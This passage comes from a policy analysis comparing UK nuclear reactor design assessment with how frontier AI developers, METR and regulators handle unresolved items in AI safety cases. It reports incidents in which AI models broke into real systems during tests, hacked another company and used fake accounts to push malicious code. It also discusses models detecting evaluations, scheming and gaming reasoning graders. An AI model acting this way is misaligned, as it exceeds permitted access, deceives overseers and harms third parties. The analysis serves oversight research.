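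Foreign assessments could save some work. A new policy on using other regulators' judgements accompanied the May changes, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment* (2026). ONR had already said in 2024 that it was willing to discuss judging a design acceptable while deferring the UK-specific submissions, which would be another way of accepting an incomplete case. The deferred submissions could include the ALARP demonstration, since ONR identifies this as one of the biggest differences between British and foreign requirements.

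The May statement does not mention interim confirmation, but in it the regulators say they intend to issue one joint decision on a design's acceptability. In 2011, ONR had all 31 issues on the EPR and the Environment Agency had only two, and each regulator could describe its own position. A single document would need some way to show when one regulator is satisfied and the other is not.

Some companies are now bypassing GDA and applying directly for a site licence. To grant the licence, ONR needs roughly the confidence it would have after Step 2. It then needs information equivalent to Step 3 before it releases the hold point for safety-related construction. Like interim acceptance, this lets a project advance with part of its safety case unfinished. However, the hold point is legally binding, whereas the restriction in the 2011 letters was only ONR's "current intent".

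### When a confirmation runs out

Every GDA output, including a statement, is valid for ten years. To renew it, the requesting party must review its safety and security cases as the operator of an existing nuclear site would in a ten-yearly safety review. ONR expects this to take less work than the original assessment, but it may require design improvements that have become reasonably practicable.

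The EPR's ten-year confirmation was due to expire in December 2022. ONR's list of completed assessments shows no renewal, but the list is too brief to rule one out. Expiry would have made little difference at Hinkley Point C, where construction was already under way.

The same list shows no renewal of the AP1000's confirmation either, but that confirmation is valid until March 2027, about when the regulators plan to publish their new guidance. After it expires, a company could still apply to build an AP1000 but could no longer rely on ONR's undertaking not to reopen the matters it settled in 2017.

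## How are frontier AI safety cases accepted today when items remain open?

The company that builds a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, also decides whether the model's safety case is good enough. Some companies publish the case, name its weak points and let outsiders criticise it, but outside reviewers cannot stop a release, and developers are generally free to leave open items unresolved. In October 2026, reviewers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the developer Anthropic that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. But the reviewers thought Anthropic's evidence was much too weak to rule out misalignment.

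### From safety cases to risk reports

Two papers brought the safety case to frontier AI in 2024. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer could argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm. Eventually, a developer might also rely on the judgement of AI advisers that had proved credible. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues discussed how companies and governments could use safety cases.

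Anthropic published a trial version the next year, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that the risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released the report with an internal review and a review by METR.

The sabotage risk report became a regular document because Anthropic was finding it hard to tell whether its models had crossed its danger threshold for the automation of AI research. It therefore promised a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote its safety policy, the Responsible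 Scaling Policy, and replaced the reports for individual models with periodic risk reports covering all its deployed models.

A risk report estimates how large a risk is but, unlike the safety cases that ONR assessed, need not show that the risk meets an outside standard. Anthropic's August 2026 report has a section on the benefits of the company operating at the frontier, according to the table of contents in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critical reading by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. British law also allows a company to weigh risk against cost, but there the regulator can reject the company's conclusion.

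### What Anthropic argued in August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and covers models up to 15 July. Its misalignment section rests on eight claims, which Anthropic made with varying confidence.

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|
| 1. Strong abilities to do harm covertly | Models are unlikely to have them |
| 2. Known misalignment | Expected harm is low |
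| 3. Unknown, severe misalignment that is pervasive | Very unlikely |
| 4. Unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Expected harm is low |
| 5. Safeguards against known and context-dependent misalignment | Likely to mitigate catastrophic harm |
| 6. Safeguards against unknown, pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm |
| 7. Threat modelling | Sufficient |
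| 8. Misalignment that someone engineers deliberately | Risk is low |

The first six claims make up three lines of defence. The models probably can't do much harm unnoticed, they probably aren't inclined to try, and if they did try, the company would probably catch or contain the attempt. The argument can still hold if one line fails, as long as the others are strong.

Anthropic supported the third claim with four separate arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, the way it had trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. None was enough by itself. Anthropic judged pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on each of two arguments and only "somewhat unlikely" based on each of the other two, but "very unlikely" based on all four together.

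That step is reasonable if the four arguments can fail independently, which was also the question about the EPR's two computer platforms. But several could fail together if a model recognises when it is being tested. Such a model could behave well in the alignment tests, and earlier generations could have done the same, which would make the company's past experience misleading too. Anthropic listed this among four limitations, writing that awareness of evaluation "may be more prevalent than we believe". The other three were that models might have stronger covert abilities than the company thought, that abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow, and that context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

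These limitations are open items in the ordinary sense, but they are worded as ways the conclusion might be wrong. A developer would first have to turn a worry such as "models might have stronger abilities than we believe" into a piece of work, such as a test that the model could not recognise as a test, before it could finish it as EDF and AREVA finished a flooding analysis.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk since February from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also said it did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, its strongest at the time. Anthropic's report covers that model too, since much of the argument concerns what models might do inside the company.

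### METR's qualified agreement

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or the training meant to make the models well behaved. Of the eight claims, they relied mostly on the first.

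They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, which is a more basic criticism than saying that some evidence is missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method gives a result of "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A "low" result then multiplies the odds that the risk is low by only 1.5, however carefully the company applied the method.

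METR also thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models, one of the three lines of defence, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It reached this view after reading some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report.

Limited capability is a good reason to think a model safe today, but it will not last. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the length of the software tasks that models complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take a skilled human. They found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would have grown by about 85% between 15 July, when Anthropic's report stopped, and 20 October, when METR published its review. The measure doesn't track the ability to do harm covertly, so this growth cannot show that the first claim has failed,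 but it does suggest that the claim needs checking every few months.

Checking a model's abilities is also getting harder. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread instructions and chose poor measures of success.

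Anthropic does not appear to have published a plan that answers each of METR's criticisms and sets a date for it. METR did not require one. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it on the internal risk report alone. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but the public learned of the criticisms only because Anthropic allowed publication.

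### Can METR hold Anthropic to anything?

Anthropic has since given METR much better access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, according to the Japanese journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's published risk analysis.

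Two publications in November show what this changed. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this danger. Anthropic could still remove confidential information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

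So METR could publish a disagreement about whether the company had crossed one of its own thresholds, but readers could not check most of the best evidence for either view. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to read it.

The blogger Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the people it examines, and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The point about authority is correct and matters most here. ONR could keep an issue open until EDF and AREVA produced an adequate flooding analysis, but Anthropic can proceed even if METR judges its report inadequate. Publication still puts some pressure on a company that wants a reputation for safety, and METR's criticisms have been sharp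 enough to suggest that its social ties have not silenced it.

### The earlier review of the February report

METR had reached much the same position six months earlier. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed, but said it would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence.

Anthropic had relied heavily on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. More fundamentally, METR thought Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

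METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. ONR did something similar with the AP1000, taking reassurance from its own risk analysis.

Anthropic revised the February report in response, and METR wrote a second review of the expected changes. Among the AI reviews, this exchange is the closest to those that closed the EPR's issues. But in its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. An inspector who wrote that about a GDA Issue would have had to leave the issue open. The exchange between Anthropic and METR ended with both documents published and the disagreement unresolved.

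### Commitments that resemble resolution plans

Anthropic's closest equivalent to a resolution plan is its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public set of dated goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic hopes the roadmap will push departments to work together on goals that no single team could meet.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met two of the goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the research goal with more detailed goals for those projects. This is real progress, and outsiders could see it. But both goals were to start or write something, and a company can do that without closing a gap in its safety case.

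Unlike EDF and AREVA with their resolution plans, Anthropic chooses its own goals, judges whether it has met them, and can replace them. It can also release a model without meeting them.

The policy also changes quickly. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and during the period the August report covers, it revised its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. Many of the revisions were clarifications. One revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance, the power to request an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Still, to judge whether the company has met its standard, a reader first has to check which version applied.

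Critics say the February rewrite removed the most important commitment. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of abandoning its unilateral promise to slow or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the changes were necessary for flexibility. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, partly supports the change, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't keep. It also warns that other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

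Three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July show why it matters whether anyone has to close an open item. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and a mistake in the test environment had connected them to the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in the documents that accompanied earlier models, but they were still open when they contributed to the break-ins.

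Anthropic then changed some of its practices and looked for more cases. It had found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but this search missed some transcripts that also involved internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company discovered a fourth incident, which it had overlooked, while gathering material for an outside review by METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others that were as severe or worse.

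The second episode concerns a gap that nobody had listed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported in August that Anthropic had run the exchanges over eleven months. Anthropic disclosed the lapse and downgraded the rating it had given itself in February.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also accept their own cases. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Google DeepMind uses the term "safety case" in its Frontier Safety Framework, where it sets its own hold point and releases it itself. If a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, the company will not make it generally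 available until a corporate governance body has found the safety case adequate.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems, after an agent under test had hacked another company, Hugging Face. The newsletter *X-Risk Weekly* (X-Risk Daily, 2026) reported this and also that OpenAI had delayed a model's release, citing a safety review. These decisions show that a developer can hold itself back when it sees a serious problem. However, OpenAI did not publish a list of what it had to fix before resuming, which makes the decisions harder to compare with interim acceptance.

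Safety documents vary in how they treat open items, and an item can appear in a document without affecting its conclusion. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* examined how several companies dealt with the danger that misalignment could spread among copies of a model after release. OpenAI and xAI did not address it in the documents for GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.1, although OpenAI gave much more evidence about related risks. Meta combined its evidence into an overall assessment but left this danger out. Anthropic's report on Mythos discussed the danger well, in the author's view, but did not mention it again when assessing the overall risk.

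METR has also assessed several companies at once, in a pilot they joined voluntarily. Between February and March 2026, it examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union allows some AI developers to submit an interim report before the full one. Under its AI Act, developers must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models, and most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. A company that signs the code gives the EU's AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model on the market. The full report can be up to 15 business days late if the company provides an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good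 faith.

The interim report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold, and how the company decided to proceed. It must also describe any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The concession applies to late paperwork, so the company does not have to list unsolved safety problems or plan how to solve them. Its time limit is stricter than that of ONR's interim confirmation, at three weeks rather than ten years. But the model is already on the market during those three weeks, whereas nobody could build a reactor with only an interim confirmation.

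The AI Act also contains something closer to a binding resolution plan. If a developer offers specific measures against a systemic risk during talks with the AI Office, the European Commission can make them legally binding. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. It could presumably keep a model off the market until the developer fixed a named fault, but it does not approve models in advance. Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open its first formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month.

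The American states mostly require disclosure.

| Law | Main duties on large developers | Power to hold a release until named items close |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks; under the code, provide a model report | No advance approval, but the Commission can restrict market access |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | None |
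| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | None among its main provisions |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | None among its main provisions |

California also requires a developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment when it releases a new frontier model. The attorney general can seek penalties if the developer breaks the law, but no official has to find the assessment convincing. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois audits may come to matter more, because they will be the first that a state requires every year, as the law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could report that a company had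 not followed its own framework, but that is different from deciding that the model is safe enough.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, describes three major proposals that would each let the federal government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

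### The two models withdrawn in June

Even without such a law, the US government has already forced a developer to withdraw models. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described these events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

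For 19 days, the government kept a product out of use, as ONR had said it would do with an unfinished reactor design. But ONR had published the issues it raised, the plans for resolving them and its reasons for closing them. There appears to be no public list of what was wrong with Anthropic's two models, what the company had to change, or what conditions applied when the models came back. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, The Information reported. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials had a precise list of faults and checked that Anthropic had dealt with every one, or changed their minds for other reasons.

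## Would interim acceptance work for a frontier AI safety case?

Interim acceptance could work for the parts of a safety case that engineers already know how to finish, such as monitoring and computer security. It would not work for the question of whether a model has hidden aims, because the 2010 rules required regulators to believe that every open issue was resolvable, and nobody can yet say what evidence would settle this one. Even for the easier parts, someone other than the developer would need the power to stop the next step, and the first hold would have to come before the developer started using the model internally.

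### The parts and their counterparts

| Part of the UK process | What could play the role for AI | Does it exist in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen design | A fixed version of the model, with its tools, permissions and safeguards | Partly. Developers fix versions, but no outsider has to agree to changes |
| GDA Issue | An open item with a stated test for closing it | Partly. Some companies publish limitations, mostly without such a test |
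| Resolution plan | A dated plan for each item | Partly. Anthropic has a roadmap of dated goals, which it can replace |
| Closure panel | Outside evaluators who decide when an item is closed | Evaluators exist, but they cannot keep an item open |
| Hold point | A bar on internal use, release or further training | Mostly voluntary |
| Expiry date | A date on which the acceptance lapses | No. Risk reports have coverage dates, but nothing lapses |
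| Assessment finding | A task for whoever runs the model | No formal equivalent |

A developer can freeze a model more exactly than EDF and AREVA could freeze a reactor design. The weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, are computer files, and a digital fingerprint shows whether anyone has altered them. But the danger also depends on what surrounds the weights. In tests, Claude models broke into real computer systems partly because of a mistake in the test environment, which engineers could have corrected without changing the weights. A frozen version would therefore have to include the model's tools, permissions, filters and monitoring.

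The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expected a committee to oversee how the reactor designer categorised changes made after the freeze. An AI developer could handle new tools and filters in the same way, but retraining is harder to fit into this process. When EDF and AREVA added a storey to two of the EPR's buildings, engineers could work out which other parts of the safety case the change affected. Training a model further to remove one fault may change its behaviour elsewhere in ways nobody can predict, so work on one item could reopen another.

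One issue on the EPR's list was meant to catch such effects. EDF and AREVA's *Resolution Plan for GI-UKEPR-CC-02* covered any design changes that came out of the other issues, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) checked that the final documents reflected them consistently. The last item on an AI register could be to rerun the main tests on the final model.

AI developers have already published material that could go into a list of open items. Anthropic, for example, wrote in an earlier risk report that it hoped to "improve the coverage of internal monitoring". To make that an open item, the company would have to state how much activity its monitors miss now, the most they may miss, and the date by which it will meet that limit. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who specialise in safety assurance, recommend a similar tool from other safety-critical industries in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*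 (2026). This is the hazard log, which an organisation can link to a tracking system that allocates the work on each hazard. The three think AI developers are well placed to keep such logs because developers already publish so much about the risks of their models.

Outside evaluators are becoming more common. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators that hold no equity in the company they assess and do not depend on it. Gyges would set a higher standard, and thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants.

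Capacity may be as serious a problem as independence. ONR spent almost 6,000 staff days closing the AP1000's issues. The six METR staff with access to Anthropic's internal systems, each working 220 days a year, would need about four and a half years to do the same amount of work. An AI register would probably be much shorter than the AP1000's, but new models arrive far more often than new reactor designs.

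The closest recent equivalent to a hold point is a pause in training at Anthropic. After the break-ins, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on unreleased models in its higher-risk environments for several weeks. It restarted most of the training after building a new classifier to monitor the environments. Some environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand, and others until an updated classifier was ready. Stating what had to happen before each group could reopen met most of the requirements of a hold point, but Anthropic had set the conditions itself and could have waived them.

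Assessment findings have no obvious recipient, because AI has no equivalent of the site licensee. Developers often run their own models, so a finding would pass from one department to another. If a company publishes a model's weights, no single operator can take on the findings and the company can't recall the model, so very little could safely wait until after release.

### An invented register

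The register below, the company, the model and all the numbers are invented. Suppose the company finishes training a model on 1 March 2027. It wants the model to run experiments inside the company as an unsupervised agent from 1 May, and it plans a public release on 1 July.

Under the 2010 test, a gap that is critical to the next step leads to a hold if the company has a credible way to settle it, and to a refusal if it doesn't. Any other gap is recorded as a finding to settle later.

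| Open item | Result | Closing evidence | Date | Hold point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring coverage.** Monitors see 92% of what agents do inside the company | Hold | Thirty days of logs without an unmonitored session, and detection of all 300 planted acts of sabotage | 24 April | Unsupervised internal work |
| **Hidden misalignment.** The model behaves well in tests but often recognises them | Refusal | None that anyone can yet specify | None | Unsupervised internal work |
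| **Capability test.** The model solves 94% of the tasks in a hacking test | Hold | A harder test that finds the model's limits, or safeguards built on the assumption that it has none | 15 June | Public release |
| **Security of the weights.** Forty employees can each copy them without a second person's approval | Hold | Two-person approval on every route, and a failed attempt by an outside team to steal a dummy file | 15 March | Copying the weights to another data centre |
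| **Incident response.** The company can shut the model down but has not rehearsed this with customers | Later finding | A rehearsal in which the three largest customers lose access within an hour | 31 August | Opening the service to more customers |

The monitoring item is most like a GDA Issue, because the company knows what is missing and how to supply it. Under the formula behind the EPR's software tests, catching 300 planted sabotage attempts without a miss would support a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. This holds only if the planted attempts resemble what the model would really do, and a new model might try something its testers had not thought of.

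The weights need protection from the moment they exist, so the company should have closed that item before training ended. Once the weights exist, the best register entry is one that sets an early date for closing the item and bans further copies.

The capability item could close in the company's favour or against it. If the model also solves nearly all the harder tasks, the company will have to assume the model has the dangerous ability and rely on safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report of that name, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had already saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top for the tests to measure further progress.

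Incident response is a finding only because the company can already shut the model down in its own systems. A useful rehearsal with customers has to wait until customers are using the model, just as a pump test has to wait for the pump. If the company had no working shutdown, incident response would have to be a hold.

The regulator would refuse the requested use over hidden misalignment. The company could apply again for a narrower use, in which a person approves each action that affects the company's systems and the model cannot access its own weights or training code. This would not settle the question of the model's aims, but the safety case would depend less on the answer.

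An inspector might reasonably be more lenient about that item. ONR accepted the EPR without an adequate case on human factors, partly because the plant did not seem overly sensitive to human error. An AI developer could similarly argue that a model's aims hardly matter if it is too weak to do serious harm, which was METR's main reason for agreeing that Anthropic's risk was low. In the invented register, however, the capability test is near its ceiling, so the company cannot show that the model is weak. A panel that reviewed the five items separately could miss this connection.

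### The hazard exists before the case is finished

While ONR and the designers argued about the EPR and the AP1000, neither reactor existed in Britain, so an unresolved issue endangered nobody there. A trained model can do damage while evaluators are still reading its safety case, because someone could steal it or its developer could use it internally. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that misalignment was more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through use by customers, so a hold on public release alone would come after the more dangerous stage.

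The best reply is to move the hold earlier. Anthropic has a review process before internal deployment, which could serve as a hold point if someone outside the company had a say in it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would start earlier still. It proposes that companies first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, and that regulators might later require a structured case that a run is acceptably safe. It compares this case to the safety cases required for building and operating nuclear plants, and argues that sharing the assessment would add little to the work companies already do.

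HSE could assess reactor designs with incomplete details because the safety case fixed the main safety limits that later design work had to respect. A safety case made before an AI model is trained is weaker in this respect. The developer can fix the amount of computing power and the training method in advance, but these do not limit what the model will be able or inclined to do.

A hold on internal use avoids that problem, because by then there is a model to test, but testing a model means using it. Anthropic's break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests, and so did a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models. Anthropic reports that in that incident Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access. Evaluators can isolate a model more strictly, but they may then learn less about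 how it behaves in realistic conditions.

### What does "resolvable" mean without established engineering?

When ONR's inspectors judged that an issue could be resolved, they could draw on design codes, operating experience from similar reactors and decades of research. They could still be wrong, as they were about the AP1000's pressure vessels, but everyone agreed on what the code required of a vessel.

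Several writers doubt that AI has anything comparable. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra describes the science of losing control of AI as "nascent" and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra does such evaluations herself, having worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear by comparison. On the use of AI in the nuclear industry, *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) similarly suggests that traditional safety cases for AI will struggle to provide the certainty that nuclear applications require.

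There has been some progress on hidden misalignment. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from OpenAI and Apollo Research that a training method cut scheming, or covertly pursuing other aims, from over 10% to under 1%. The developer might then accept the rest as residual risk. But these figures cover only the scheming that testers observed, and a model that had learned to hide it better could produce the same result.

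Under the 2010 test, regulators refuse acceptance if nobody knows how to resolve an item. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) takes the same position in its proposal for a single project to build highly capable AI. The project's technical teams would have to make a safety case to its board at a series of thresholds, and stop if they could not, even if the only reason was that nobody yet understood how to make one. The paper acknowledges that full safety cases were not yet possible for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so the project might have to stop for a long time.

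This answer is logically sound, but it would put the people applying it under great pressure, because a refusal with no known way forward amounts to an indefinite ban on that use. They would be tempted to accept a research programme as a resolution plan. But a programme to study hidden misalignment cannot meet ONR's standard for a credible plan, however well funded, because its own researchers don't know whether it will succeed.

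The ALARP test doesn't make the argument work either. Feakins and colleagues note that if there is any chance of an existential catastrophe, the severity seems infinite and an ordinary risk calculation breaks down. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem by giving the developer a point to stop adding safeguards. But someone still has to estimate how much each safeguard reduces the risk, and for hidden misalignment those estimates would be close to guesswork.

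### A pump cannot recognise a test

ONR could assume that a valve which worked on a test rig would work the same way in a power station under the same conditions. But an AI model may behave well because it has detected a test. This is more damaging than ordinary uncertainty, because 50,000 passes on the same kind of test are no more convincing than 50 if the model can tell tests from real demands.

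The difficulty has already led to a disagreement about real evidence. In the AI Security Institute's incident, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic agreed that newer models behaved better but disagreed about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of being evaluated. A closure panel would have to decide between those explanations before counting the better behaviour as evidence.

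Evaluators could rely less on tests and more on watching the model do real work, with its permissions widened in stages. HSE accepted something similar for reactors when it wrote that procurement, later testing or commissioning was sometimes the only way to validate a safety case. Watching real work would help to find fairly common bad behaviour, but it would do little to rule out behaviour that a model shows only in rare, high-stakes situations, because months of routine work may not include one.

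Evaluators can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This evidence loses value if training rewards the model for reasoning that looks good, since the model may learn to write what its trainers want to see. Mowshowitz lists a section on exposing models' reasoning to grading pressure among the contents of Anthropic's August report. A register would therefore need to record how the model was trained as well as how it performed.

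### Models that change faster than items close

The EPR's issues took a year to close, and the AP1000's took more than five. Developers replace their models within months, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as in the previous year. A ten-year confirmation like ONR's would still be in force long after the model had been replaced.

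One remedy is to tie acceptance to a single version and let it expire after, say, three months. METR's reviews suggest that this timetable would be tight but possible. Its review of Anthropic's misalignment case came out 97 days after the last date the report covered, so a three-month acceptance running from that date would already have lapsed. An earlier review was quicker. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, received a revised version on 3 March and published its findings on both versions on 12 March.

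A short expiry solves the problem of stale evidence, but it allows a developer to avoid finishing an awkward item by letting the acceptance lapse, releasing a successor and starting again with a new register. Requiring open items to carry over to the next model, unless the developer could show that they no longer applied, would close this loophole. But most of the evidence would not carry over, since it concerned the old version. Several times a year, the evaluators would face the problem ONR had when Westinghouse returned with a changed AP1000.

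### Who controls the next step?

ONR could wait for a better analysis because nobody could build a reactor without its consent. But AI developers need no general permission to start using a model internally or begin another training run.

A company could bind itself in advance, for example by giving an outside evaluator a veto over internal deployment while certain items were open. A contract that the company could not cancel alone would be stronger than a policy. But developers value their freedom to change course. Mowshowitz reports Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", a weaker supplement to its main safety policy, has no binding provisions on internal deployments. In its defence, Amodei again cited flexibility, which a hold point takes away.

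A law could create the missing power without waiting for companies to volunteer. It would have to cover internal use, and inspectors would need to see what a company was doing with unannounced models. Unlike the construction of a reactor, which a regulator could hardly miss, internal use of a model can begin without anyone outside the company knowing.

### Does naming the gaps make a case honest?

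Many researchers who make the nuclear comparison think it offers lessons for AI regulation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that work on domestic safety regulation was "quite optimistic" about building on proven frameworks, for example by making developers show that they keep certain risks below set thresholds. These researchers mostly support safety cases or regulation in general, so their work only indirectly supports accepting an unfinished case.

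The argument for conditional acceptance is easier to find in the assurance literature. Feakins and colleagues say that one purpose of building a safety argument is to identify gaps in the steps a company has taken. They also want a named "risk owner" to decide whether to accept each residual risk or spend more on reducing it. With a register of these risks and their owners, a company could not easily bury a weakness on page 68 of a risk report, because someone would have to sign for it. The register would also direct work to particular gaps, as the EPR's list did in 2012.

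The opposing argument is that people will forget the gaps once a safety case has interim acceptance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create "a false sense of safety", especially about unpredictable failures with severe effects. For example, a register drawn up during Anthropic's eleven-month lapse in its bioweapon filters would not have included the lapse. The paper also leaves open whether safety cases suit such a fast-changing technology.

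Feakins and colleagues share part of this concern. They use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms what a company has already decided. They also discuss the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's criticism that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout a system's life. That is a fair description of good practice, but it does not show that a company in a hurry would follow it.

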